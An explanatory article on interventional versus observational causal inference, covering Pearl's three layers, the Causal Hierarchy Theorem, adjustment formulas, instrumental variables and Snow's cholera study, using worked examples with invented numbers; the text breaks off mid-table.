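# Interventional Experiments: When Finding Out Requires Changing the World

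## Watching, intervening and acting in order to learn

In an interventional experiment, an investigator changes one part of a system and records what happens to the rest, as when doctors toss a coin to decide which patients get a new drug. In an observational study, the investigator records the system without changing it, as an astronomer does when charting a planet's orbit. The difference matters because people often want to know what would happen if they changed something, and observation alone may not be enough to find out. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have all worked on the subject, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

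A hallway has one lamp and two switches, A and B, but only one switch works the lamp. A new lodger wants to know which, so she watches for a week. On evenings when her housemate is in, both switches are up and the lamp is on. When he is out, both are down and the lamp is off. She is learning by observation, which means recording what a system does without setting any of its variables (a variable is anything that can take different values, such as the position of a switch). By the end of the week she can predict perfectly from either switch whether the lamp is on, but she can't tell which switch works it because her housemate flips both together.

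So one evening while he is out, she pushes B up, and the hallway stays dark. She pushes A up, and the lamp comes on. Each push is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside, so the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. The switches, the wiring and the lamp make up the target system, the part of the world her question is about.

The housemate is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. He moves B and also lights the lamp through A, so B and the lamp change together. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the standard example of a barometer. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts storms, but turning it doesn't cause one.

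But acting is not enough by itself. Woodward imagines an experimenter who turns the barometer's needle by hand, but checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match. The needle still predicts storms without causing them. The lodger would make the same mistake if she pushed B up only when she heard a key in the door. The usual protection is randomisation. She tosses a coin each evening to decide where B goes, because the toss has no connection with her housemate's habits or anything else that affects the lamp.

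### Seeing and setting

A structural causal model is a way of writing all this down. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds it from four parts: background factors that the model does not explain, variables that it does explain, a function for each of these variables that sets its value from the others and the background, and probabilities for the background factors. In the hallway, the background factor is whether the housemate is in; suppose he is in on half of all evenings. Switch A is up if he is in, switch B is up if he is in, and the lamp is on if A is up. Each function represents a mechanism in the world. Investigators usually do not know the functions and are trying to learn about them.

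The notation do(X=x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x. To work out its consequences, one replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function and all the background probabilities unchanged. In the hallway, P(lamp on | B up), the probability that the lamp is on given that somebody sees B up, is 1. But P(lamp on | do(B up)) is one half. The lodger, rather than her housemate, now sets B, so its position no longer gives any information about him, and the lamp is on exactly as often as he is in.

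Bareinboim and colleagues use dice to show how much the two quantities can differ. Somebody rolls two dice and reports only their sum and difference. The difference is zero one time in six. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is certainly zero. If the reporter instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, which is do(sum=2), the chance of a zero difference is again one in six, because misreporting the sum doesn't change the dice.

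Their medical example is an invented population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to some disease. Of these, 95% show a symptom, high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, compared with 70% of those who don't take it. Every non-resistant patient who takes it dies, though 30% of them would have lived without it.

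| | Survival among patients seen to take or not take the drug | Survival if an official imposes the choice on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 74% | 25% |
| No drug | 32% | 40% |

Giving everyone the drug would kill people, even though the hospital records make it look beneficial. The doctors were unknowingly giving it to the people most likely to live. On these figures, about three in four of those who took the drug were resistant, compared with one in twenty of those who did not. When the official makes everyone take it, the doctors' choice is no longer part of the model, leaving only the drug's own average effect, which is to lower survival by 15 percentage points.

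No responsible official would give a whole population the drug to find this out. A randomised trial estimates the same two numbers from a sample, by assigning treatment with a coin toss instead of leaving it to doctors' judgement. Survival among the patients assigned to the drug then estimates survival under do(drug), subject to chance variation, and survival in the other group estimates survival under do(no drug). The example is contrived, but the problem is general. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that observational data alone almost never determine what an intervention would do.

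### Two meanings of "intervention"

Many philosophers of science use "intervention" to mean something a scientist does. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich adopts Isabelle Peschard's definition of an intervention as a "deliberate and targeted perturbation of any physical system", made to observe and measure the resulting changes and so learn something new about the system. An intervention in this sense needs an agent, a purpose and a physical act.

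Woodward's sense needs none of these. For him an intervention on X with respect to Y is any change in X that has the right causal history, and he lists four conditions:

1. The intervention is the only thing fixing X. The lodger's hand sets switch B and her housemate's no longer does.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The lodger must not lean on A while reaching for B. In medicine the familiar failure is the placebo effect, where being handed a pill helps the patient and the drug inside it does nothing.
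3. Nothing that affects Y by another route brings the intervention about. Pushing B at the sound of the key fails here.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y. Switch A stays put and nobody changes the bulb.

Some events satisfy only one of the two definitions. If a cat walking along a shelf knocks switch B up and touches nothing else, that is an intervention for Woodward but not for Peschard. If the lodger deliberately flips both switches at once to see what happens, she meets Peschard's definition, because she has perturbed the system in order to learn about it. But she has not intervened on B with respect to the lamp in Woodward's sense, and she has learned nothing about which switch works.

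Woodward also does not require that the intervention ever take place. On his account, "the moon's gravity causes the tides" is a claim about what the tides would do if something altered the moon's pull and nothing else. Perhaps no physical process could do this. Pulling the moon away with another massive body, for instance, would probably disturb the tides directly and so break the second condition. Woodward replies that physicists can still use Newtonian theory to calculate what would happen, and that this is enough to make sense of the causal claim. How far this reasoning extends is disputed. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the do-notation, has written that if the model includes the whole universe then "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside the model to intervene.

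The common slogan that finding causes requires intervention means different things depending on how "intervention" is used. In Peschard's sense, it is a fairly bold claim about method, that nobody can learn a cause without disturbing something. In Woodward's sense, it is closer to a statement of what causal claims mean. The difference matters for natural experiments, in which nature or society has separated groups much as an experimenter would have done, as when two water companies happen to supply similar households from different stretches of a river. For Woodward, such a case can contain an intervention that no scientist made. Mikhalevich, who uses Peschard's sense, counts it as learning about causes without intervening. Woodward and Mikhalevich could therefore seem to contradict each other even if they agreed on every fact about the water.

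### Acting in order to think

Neither definition covers everything people do to find something out. The most useful terms for the rest come from a study of a video game, *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*. Kirsh and Maglio (1994) define a pragmatic action as one whose main function is to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. An epistemic action is a physical action whose main function is to improve the agent's thinking by reducing the memory it requires, the number of steps it involves or the chance of error. Epistemic actions include gathering information, such as scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite, and simple tricks such as leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder.

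They chose Tetris because it seems an unlikely place to find such behaviour. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time down a board 10 squares wide and 30 high, and the player moves them left or right, rotates them or drops them to pack them into complete rows. A piece falls one square every 200 milliseconds at first and every 100 milliseconds at top speed, so players have little time for unnecessary keystrokes. If players worked out where a piece should go and then sent it there, a piece with four orientations would need 1.5 rotations on average. Players rotated every type of piece more than this reasoning predicts, and they sometimes began within 100 milliseconds, before the whole piece had appeared.

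Kirsh and Maglio doubt that the extra rotations were false starts, because a player who overshoots needs one to three further rotations to recover, and yet even experts kept making the extra ones. Their stronger evidence is that players were more likely to rotate a half-visible piece early when neither its visible part nor the column it entered in identified its shape. Rotating such a piece exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would. It is hard to see how this pattern would help a player who only wanted to get the piece into position. Players showed it even though none of those interviewed had noticed that pieces enter in different columns.

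Players also seem to have rotated pieces on the screen to avoid rotating them mentally. A physical quarter-turn took as little as 100 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 800 to 1,200 for a mental one, though that estimate comes from a pilot test with three players. Before about 1% of drops, the player moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. At every skill level, these drops started four to six squares higher than ordinary ones, which makes sense if the player was checking the aim. The detour returns the piece to the column where it began, so its only benefit is what the player learns.

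*Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, an earlier paper on the Tetris work, reports data from more than 30 players, a respectable number for its date. In a follow-up, *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that players later undid a larger share of their moves as they improved, though researchers dispute whether that trend holds over a wider range of ability. Kirsh and Maglio concede that one action can be both epistemic and pragmatic, and Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, thinks the overlap is serious enough to cast doubt on the distinction.

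An act counts as epistemic because of its function, and as an intervention (in Woodward's sense) because of its causal history. Scouting for a campsite is epistemic but doesn't set any variable of the campsite. Someone who flips a switch to get light intervenes on the switch for a purely pragmatic reason, but may still learn something.

### Three ways of acting to learn

Someone can act in order to learn by moving themselves or an instrument. The lodger could take the cover off the switches and follow the wires with a torch. Morton, in *Acting to Know*, a draft book on experiment, describes two passengers who wake on a train unsure of its route. One of them might use binoculars to look for a lake, or shine a light after dark and watch for a glint off the water. These are physical acts, and they may take a lot of skill, but they don't change the lake. Mikhalevich calls this bringing a phenomenon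 "into view", as opposed to bringing it about. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Morton also mentions calipers, which measure an object's width and often show how solid it is, and testing for solidity means squeezing the object.

Or they can change a proxy system, meaning a model, simulation or substitute organism that they study in place of the target. The lodger could wire up a copy of the hallway on a workbench and flip its switches. Researchers do this with laboratory animals and computer models of the climate. These are real interventions on the proxy, but the results apply to the target only so far as the same causes are at work in both. Woodward gives the example of seismologists' models of moving continental plates, where a process too weak to matter in a small model can become important at the scale of a real fault. Whether something is a proxy depends on the question.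 A fruit fly is the target for a biologist studying fruit flies, but a proxy for one who wants to learn about people.

The last possibility is to change the target system itself, as the lodger did when she pushed the switches. Only this is an intervention on what the question is about. Working on a representative sample still counts, so a drug trial with a few hundred patients is an experiment on the target, but testing the same drug in mice is not. This way of learning is also the most likely to have side effects on the thing people care about. A side effect is any change an experiment makes beyond the one needed to get its answer. The lodger risked very little by flipping a switch in an empty hallway. In the drug example, all the non-resistant patients assigned to the drug by coin flip would have died, and about three in ten of them would have lived without it.

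## Why observational data leave the effects of an intervention open

A longer run of records can't replace a trial unless whoever analyses the records also knows something about what produced them. This is unfortunate in the drug example, where the hospital already had records and a trial would have led to deaths. A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows why the records alone are not enough.

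Suppose a town's mayor asks all residents whether they exercise and whether they sleep well. Let X=1 if a person exercises and Y=1 if they sleep well. Half the residents exercise. Of these, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the others. So out of every 100 residents, 40 do both, 40 do neither, 10 only exercise and 10 only sleep well. The mayor wants to know whether getting people to exercise would improve their sleep.

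### Three models with the same table

In model A, exercise affects sleep. Half the people exercise, purely by chance. Four people in five sleep well if they exercise and badly if they don't, and for the fifth it is the other way round.

In model B, sleep affects exercise. Half the people sleep well, again by chance. Of the good sleepers, 80% have the energy to exercise, compared with 20% of the bad sleepers.

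In model C, exercise and sleep don't affect each other. Half the people have regular working hours, which the mayor didn't ask about. Everybody with regular hours exercises, and nobody else does. Among people with regular hours, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the others. Working hours are a confounder because they affect both exercise and sleep.

All three models produce exactly the mayor's table, but they don't all give the same result for do(X=1), which here means making everyone exercise. In A, sleep still responds to exercise as before, so 80% sleep well. In B, the mayor overrides the effect of sleep on exercise, so the share who sleep well stays at 50%. In C, half the people still have regular hours, so the share who sleep well is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 50%.

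| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep well, among people seen to exercise | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sleep well, among people seen not to exercise | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sleep well if everyone has to exercise, do(X=1) | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Sleep well if nobody may exercise, do(X=0) | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of exercise on sleep | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The effect is the difference between the two do-rows. It is large in A and absent in B and C.

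A bigger survey doesn't help, because any set of answers is equally probable under A, B and C. If the mayor starts out thinking A twice as likely as B, she should still think so after a million more answers. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) uses the pair "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" as its simplest case of two structures that we can tell apart by intervening but not by observing.

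### How much the table settles by itself

The mayor might refuse to choose among models and ask only what the table guarantees. It does guarantee something. Split the town into the people who exercise now and the people who don't. If everyone had to exercise, nothing would change for the first group, and 80% of them would sleep well. For the second group nobody knows, so call their share q:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q

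Since q lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0.4 and 0.9. If nobody were allowed to exercise, the second group would carry on as now, with 20% sleeping well. Call the unknown share for the first group r:

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × r

This lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an effect of 0.3 + 0.5 × (q − r), which can range from −0.2 to 0.8. Model A has q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, while Models B and C have q = 0.2 and r = 0.8.

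The lowest value would be correct only if every non-exerciser in the town would sleep badly if made to exercise and every exerciser would sleep well if made to stop. The mayor's table doesn't rule this out, though she may find it absurd.

The economist Charles Manski derived limits of this kind in 1990. When X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, the upper limit is the share of people for whom they agree, here 80%, and the lower limit is minus the share for whom they disagree, here 20%. The two shares add up to 1, so the interval always has width 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this is half the width of the range possible without data, which runs from −1 to 1. But the interval always contains zero, so a table alone can never establish that X has any effect on Y, however strong the correlation.

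In the hallway, which is the extreme case, each switch agreed with the lamp every evening, so judging from those observations, each switch's effect could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The true effect was 1 for switch A and 0 for switch B. In the hospital, about 70% of patients either took the drug and lived or went without it and died, so the records were consistent with an effect on survival anywhere from −30 to +70 percentage points, and the true effect was −15.

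With more answers of the same kind, the mayor can locate the two ends of the interval more precisely, but the interval is still 1 wide. Her estimate of the share of people for whom X and Y agree has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 4 percentage points with 100 people and 0.04 points with a million.

An assumption can narrow the range. If the mayor assumes that exercise never makes anybody sleep worse, then q is at least 0.2 and r is at most 0.8, so the effect lies between 0 and 0.8. The survey contributed nothing to this improvement. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of such methods, recommends that researchers add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows the range. This seems like good practice because readers can then see which part of a conclusion depends on each assumption.

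### Randomising 200 people

Now suppose the mayor shuffles 200 names, has the first 100 people exercise and the other 100 not exercise, and everyone complies. As in the drug trial, we can then use the two groups to estimate what would happen in the whole town under do(X=1) and do(X=0).

If A is true, she should expect about 80 good sleepers in the first group and 20 in the second. The standard error of each share is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, which is 0.04, and the standard error of the difference is 0.057. If B or C is true, she should expect about 50 in each group, with a standard error of 0.05 for each share and 0.071 for the difference.

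So A predicts a difference of about 0.6, while B and C predict about 0. Suppose she decides in advance to accept A if the difference exceeds 0.3. This cut-off is more than five standard errors below what A predicts and more than four above what B and C predict. She would make the wrong choice less than once in 50,000 experiments.

If the difference is 0.6, her 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.71. Unlike the interval from the survey, this one shrinks as she adds people. With 10,000 in each group, it would be about 0.02 wide.

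The experiment does not distinguish B from C, because exercise has no effect on sleep in either. To tell them apart, she would have to intervene on sleep instead. If she could make everyone sleep well, 80% of people would exercise under B and 50% under C.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, which he also calls the rungs of a ladder. Layer 1, seeing, covers probabilities such as P(Y=1 | X=1). Layer 2, doing, covers probabilities such as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Layer 3, imagining, covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. An example is whether a patient's headache, which went away after he took an aspirin, would have gone away without it.

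Bareinboim and colleagues imagine patients who choose between a human doctor and an AI one. In this example, each layer leads to a different policy.

1. At layer 1, 90% of the patients who choose the AI survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. The AI looks better.
2. At layer 2, 89% would survive if everybody had to see the AI, and 94% if everybody had to see the human. The human is better.
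3. At layer 3, patients inclined to choose the human would do slightly better with the AI (85% against 80%), and patients inclined to choose the AI would do better with the human (98% against 90%). The best policy is to give each patient the doctor they would not have chosen, and 95% would then survive.

The numbers are contrived, but the example shows that layer 3 is more than idle speculation about the past. Here the hospital could work out the layer 3 figures by combining the trial with its ordinary records. Three quarters of the patients choose the AI, and 90% of them survive with it. If 89% of all patients survive with the AI, then about 85% of the remaining quarter must survive with it too. The mayor's limits came from the same split, but here a trial supplies the total she was missing.

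Other layer 3 questions stay open after any experiment, such as whether a woman in the mayor's town who exercises and sleeps well would have slept badly if she hadn't exercised. In model A she certainly would have, because everyone who sleeps well when they exercise sleeps badly when they don't.

But in a variant of A, 60% of people sleep well only if they exercise, 20% sleep well whatever they do, and 20% sleep badly whatever they do. The survey would come out the same, because 80% of exercisers and 20% of non-exercisers would sleep well. Every experiment would come out the same too. Yet in the variant, there is a one in four chance that the woman would have slept well without exercising. Nobody can check whether she would have, because she cannot both exercise and not exercise on the same day.

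### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a theorem about how often a lower layer fails to determine a higher one. They say that a higher layer collapses to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that matches the true model on all the lower layer's probabilities also matches it on all the higher layer's. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, any model that fitted the survey perfectly would also predict every experiment correctly, and nobody would need to do the experiments.

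By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, almost all structural causal models have no layer that collapses to a lower one. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. Models that agree on every layer 3 probability are treated as the same, and each group of matching models corresponds to a point in a finite-dimensional space. "Almost all" means that the points where any collapse happens have Lebesgue measure zero, so together they take up no volume.

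A line on a sheet of paper has no area in the same sense. A dart thrown at the paper has zero probability of landing exactly on the line, even though the line exists. Similarly, a structural causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of having a collapse.

"Almost all" allows exceptions, and the hallway contains one. For switch A and the lamp alone, layer 3 collapses to layer 2, because experiments that establish that the lamp always copies the switch also establish what would have happened on any particular evening if the switch had been in the other position.

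All the exceptions are of this sort, between layers 2 and 3. Layer 2 does not collapse to layer 1 in any model. The proof shows how to build a rival to whatever model is true. In the function that sets sleep, it replaces exercise with the hidden factors that decide who exercises. Every observation stays exactly the same, but exercise no longer affects sleep. Doing this to model A gives model C. Bareinboim and colleagues do the same with their hospital example and get a model with identical records in which the drug has no effect on anyone.

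If the variables in the true model are unrelated, there is no link to remove, so the proof adds a hidden one. In another of their examples, half of all patients get a treatment, half recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. The treatment could still help. Suppose that half the patients would recover with or without it, a quarter would not recover either way, and the last quarter would recover only if treated but never get the treatment. If doctors treat half of the first group and all of the second, the records show no correlation, yet treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. So neither a correlation nor the lack of one is enough to show whether a treatment has an effect.

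For layers 2 and 3, the proof changes how a few individuals would respond while keeping the totals in every experiment fixed. The variant of A does this by replacing 20% of the town who sleep well only if they exercise, and 20% who sleep well only if they don't, with equal numbers who always sleep well and who never do. This works only if there is some randomness in how the variables are related, as there is in nearly every model but not in the lamp.

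Bareinboim and colleagues draw a corollary: "To answer questions at Layer i, one needs knowledge at Layer i or higher." They connect it with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Taken literally, the corollary is a little too strong. The mayor's table answers one layer 2 question, since it shows that making everyone exercise would leave at least 40% sleeping well. The theorem establishes that the lower layer leaves some questions at the higher layer open, but not that it leaves every such question open, or completely open.

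### A second meaning of "almost all"

Using measure zero to show that exceptions are negligible has a drawback, because the result depends on how one chooses to measure volume. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021), two of the four people behind the theorem, prove a version that avoids this problem. They show that the cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a meager set. A meager set is the union of a finite or infinite sequence of sets, each so full of holes that any region, however small, contains a smaller region that misses it entirely.

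Here, a hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests, on larger and larger samples, keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit and becomes practically certain to accept it if it is true. Ibeling and Icard show that no hypothesis lying wholly inside a meager set is verifiable, even if the investigator gets a result from every conceivable experiment at every step. So nobody could confirm by experiment that they were dealing with one of the exceptions.

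If the lodger has seen the lamp follow the switch 1,000 times out of 1,000, she would expect the same record from a lamp that fails once in a million. A single failure would refute the claim that the lamp always follows the switch, but no run of successes verifies it. Ibeling and Icard don't need this argument for the step from observation to experiment, which is the one the mayor cares about, because that step has no exceptions.

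### What the theorem leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, and they spend the second half of their chapter on ways of getting from layer 1 to layer 2. All of these combine observations with assumptions, and the theorem implies only that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations. For example, if the mayor knew that sleep doesn't affect exercise and that nothing hidden affects both, only model A would be left, and she could read the effect of 0.6 from her table. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) includes a proof of the general principle: if two models have the same causal arrows and the same observational probabilities, and each model's background factors are independent of each other, they predict the same effects for every intervention.

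Not all of science needs layer 2. A mattress company that wants to know which customers sleep badly can use the mayor's table whether A, B or C is true. Astronomers predict eclipses and census offices count people without needing to know what any intervention would do.

The corollary also requires knowledge at layer 2 but doesn't specify who has to obtain it. If the next town has already run the 200-person experiment, and the same causes are at work there, the mayor can read its report. An intervention in Woodward's sense doesn't have to be a deliberate experiment.

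### Doubts about the layers

Some people doubt that the division into layers is right. The philosopher Tim Maudlin reviewed *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's popular book on the ladder, in 2019, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite his review as an example of scepticism about whether layer 2 is meaningful. That may not be the best description, since an encyclopedia article on the book says he criticised giving counterfactuals a layer of their own. Pearl's reply, *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), posted on his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, also concentrates on the difference between layers 2 and 3.

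On that reading the complaint is understandable, because "what would happen if everyone exercised" is already a claim about something that hasn't happened. But model A and its variant predict the same result for every experiment and give different answers about the woman who sleeps well, so the two layers differ at least mathematically. Merging them would not change the gap between observation and everything else.

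The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie sent me a copy of their new book*, doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. A common reason for such doubts is that people can set the same variable in different ways. Making the town swim might affect sleep differently from making it run, in which case do(X=1) has no single effect until somebody specifies the exercise. This seems a fair criticism of careless uses of the notation. But the mayor would still need an experiment, because she would have several unknown effects instead of one.

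### How far wrong an observer can be

The effect under A differs from the effect under B by 0.6, so if both are possible, any single number the mayor names will be off by at least 0.3 in one of the two cases. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They measure error as the share of possible interventions whose outcome a learner would get wrong. For any method that uses only observations, the worst-case expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the observations perfectly. If those models differ in their predictions for situations that never occur in the observations, no number of observations will reduce this minimum to zero.

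Khanzadeh and colleagues also tested the idea on image-recognition networks. Each image showed three handwritten digits. If the first was below 5, the network had to classify the second as below 5 or not; otherwise, it had to classify the third. In the training images, the large digits were always reddish and the small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed one digit at a time, so that colour no longer had to match size, the networks, which had learned to rely on colour, gave the wrong answer for 26% of the changes.

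This preprint uses a toy task in which the researchers made colour a perfect shortcut, so the 26% does not estimate how often networks fail in ordinary use. The networks' problem was also easier to fix than the mayor's. Their training images had no large green digits and no small red ones, whereas her survey already includes every combination of exercise and sleep. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random colour, the error fell to 3% as the training set grew, although the networks still learned only from images.

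## When a causal question can be answered without a new experiment

The hospital in the drug example could have discovered without running a trial that its drug was killing people. Its doctors chose whom to treat based on blood pressure. If the hospital had recorded each patient's blood pressure along with the treatment and the result, anyone who knew how the doctors chose could have worked out what would happen if an official imposed the drug on everyone.

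### Adjusting for measured confounders

Among patients with the same blood pressure, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who is resistant to the disease. So it is fair to compare treated and untreated patients within each blood pressure group.

| | Share of all patients | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
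| Average, weighted by share of all patients | | 25% | 40% |

The bottom row matches the official's figures exactly. The calculation is an example of the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z runs over the values of the measured variables Z, which in the hospital example is blood pressure. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test, the back-door criterion, for whether a choice of Z will work. Z must contain nothing that X affects, and it must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. In the hospital, the only such path runs from the drug back to blood pressure, then back to resistance, and then forward to survival, and blood pressure blocks it. Blood pressure measured a week after treatment might not be safe to use, because the drug could have changed it.

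Answering a causal question without a new experiment depends on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain this as treatment being as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. Their example is a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, and few datasets record motivation. They also require that the treatment be well defined, which obesity is not, and that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome, which fails for vaccines. Each group of people with the same recorded characteristics must also include both treated and untreated people, so that their outcomes can be compared.

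The records can't show whether anything is missing. If the doctors had also gone by how ill each patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, the adjusted figures could be wrong with no sign of it in the data.

### Do-calculus on a known graph

Sometimes there is a way round a confounder that nobody has measured. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Pearl's do-calculus (1995) consists of three rules for rewriting a probability that contains a "do":

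1. Drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, given everything else in the expression.
2. Replace do(z) with merely seeing z, if z and the outcome are connected only through z's effects.
3. Drop do(z) if z has no influence on the outcome.

The graph determines when each rule applies. If an investigator can use the rules to remove every "do", the effect is identifiable, meaning the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it.

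Suppose the mayor has no data on working hours, which she suspects affect both exercise and sleep. She does ask people whether they are physically tired at bedtime, and 75% of exercisers are, compared with 25% of non-exercisers. Among exercisers, 90% of those who are tired and 50% of those who aren't sleep well. Among non-exercisers, the figures are 50% and 10%. These numbers are consistent with her original table, in which 80% of exercisers and 20% of non-exercisers sleep well.

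If exercise affects sleep only by making people tired, and working hours don't directly affect tiredness, she can work in two steps. Nothing confounds exercise and tiredness, so making everyone exercise would make 75% of them tired, and stopping everyone would leave 25% tired. For the effect of tiredness on sleep she adjusts for exercise. If everyone were tired, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% would sleep well, and if nobody were, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% would. Putting the steps together:

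- P(sleep well | do(exercise)) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6
- P(sleep well | do(no exercise)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

So the effect is 0.2, a third of the raw difference. This is the front-door adjustment, and in general it reads:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The result is elegant, but the mayor probably shouldn't believe it, because irregular hours make people tired and exercise could help sleep by reducing worry.

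For other graphs, the effect can't be computed from observations. If X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both, with nothing else measured, the rules can't remove the "do". Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with this graph and identical observations, in which setting X to 1 gives Y=1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Researchers have also proved the rules complete, so if they can't remove the "do", no other method can compute the effect from the same graph and data. It is hard to tell by intuition which graphs allow an answer. Pearl has described struggling with one until Bareinboim told him to try the do-calculus, which solved it in a few lines.

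### Instrumental variables

Suppose a gym in the mayor's town once raffled free passes. Afterwards, 70% of the winners exercise, compared with 50% of the losers, and 54% of the winners sleep well, compared with 50% of the losers. So among every 100 winners, 20 more people exercise and 4 more sleep well than among 100 losers. If the pass helps sleep only through exercise, the effect of exercise on sleeping well is 4/20, or 0.2. Working hours don't bias this estimate, because the draw spread people with regular hours evenly between winners and losers.

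The raffle is an instrumental variable, or instrument. It changes X, shares no causes with Y, and affects Y only through X. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of X on Y using an instrument Z, Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two variables move together. Because the raffle is a yes-or-no instrument, the formula gives the same result as 4/20.

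A pass that also let people use the sauna would break the assumption. And unless exercise affects everybody equally, 0.2 is the average effect only for people who exercise because they won, assuming that winning discouraged nobody from exercising. The effect may be different for people who would have exercised anyway.

In 1990, the economist Joshua Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate that white veterans were earning about 15% less in the early 1980s than they would have without serving. Draft numbers were random, but that doesn't guarantee that they affected earnings only through military service. Some men with unlucky numbers may have stayed in college to avoid the army, and college affects earnings.

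### Reading direction from the noise

The mayor's table fit two explanations equally well: exercise affects sleep, or sleep affects exercise. With finer measurements, she might be able to tell which is right. The best-known method for doing this is LiNGAM ("linear non-Gaussian acyclic model"), which Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues proposed in 2006.

Suppose each person's exercise, X, is one unit above or below average, by chance. Their sleep score, Y, is X plus some other influence that also adds or subtracts one unit by chance, so Y is 2, 0 or −2. If the mayor predicts sleep from exercise with the line Y = X, her errors are +1 or −1 equally often, whatever the person's exercise. If she predicts exercise from sleep, the best line is X = Y/2. Her error is then always zero for people with a sleep score of 2 or −2, and always one unit for people with a score of 0. The size of the error therefore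 depends on sleep, which shouldn't happen if sleep were the cause and the other influences on exercise were independent of it, so exercise must be the cause.

The trick fails if both influences follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), because the errors are then independent of the predictor in both directions. LiNGAM therefore assumes that at least one influence is non-Gaussian. It also assumes that the effects are linear, that there are no causal loops and that no hidden factor affects both variables. Later versions relax some of these conditions and add others. Hidden common causes are the usual reason for doubting an observational study, so a method that assumes there are none seems better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to settling them.

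### Snow and the cholera

Sometimes events have already created most of the conditions an experiment would need. John Snow, a London doctor, proposed in 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something that came from other patients, often in drinking water. Most of his colleagues blamed foul air.

During the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, the two companies that piped water to much of south London both drew it from a stretch of the Thames polluted by the city's sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company stayed at Battersea. The companies had once competed for customers, so many streets had pipes from both, and next-door neighbours drank different water because of a choice made by a landlord or previous occupier. Neighbours breathed the same air, so when cholera returned, foul air could hardly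 explain a difference in how often they caught it.

In 1854 Snow got the addresses of people who had died and went from house to house asking who supplied the water. Many tenants had no idea. He found that he could tell by adding silver nitrate, which reacts with salt, because the Southwark and Vauxhall water was about 40 times as salty. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) he reported these figures for the first seven weeks of the epidemic:

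| Supplier | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
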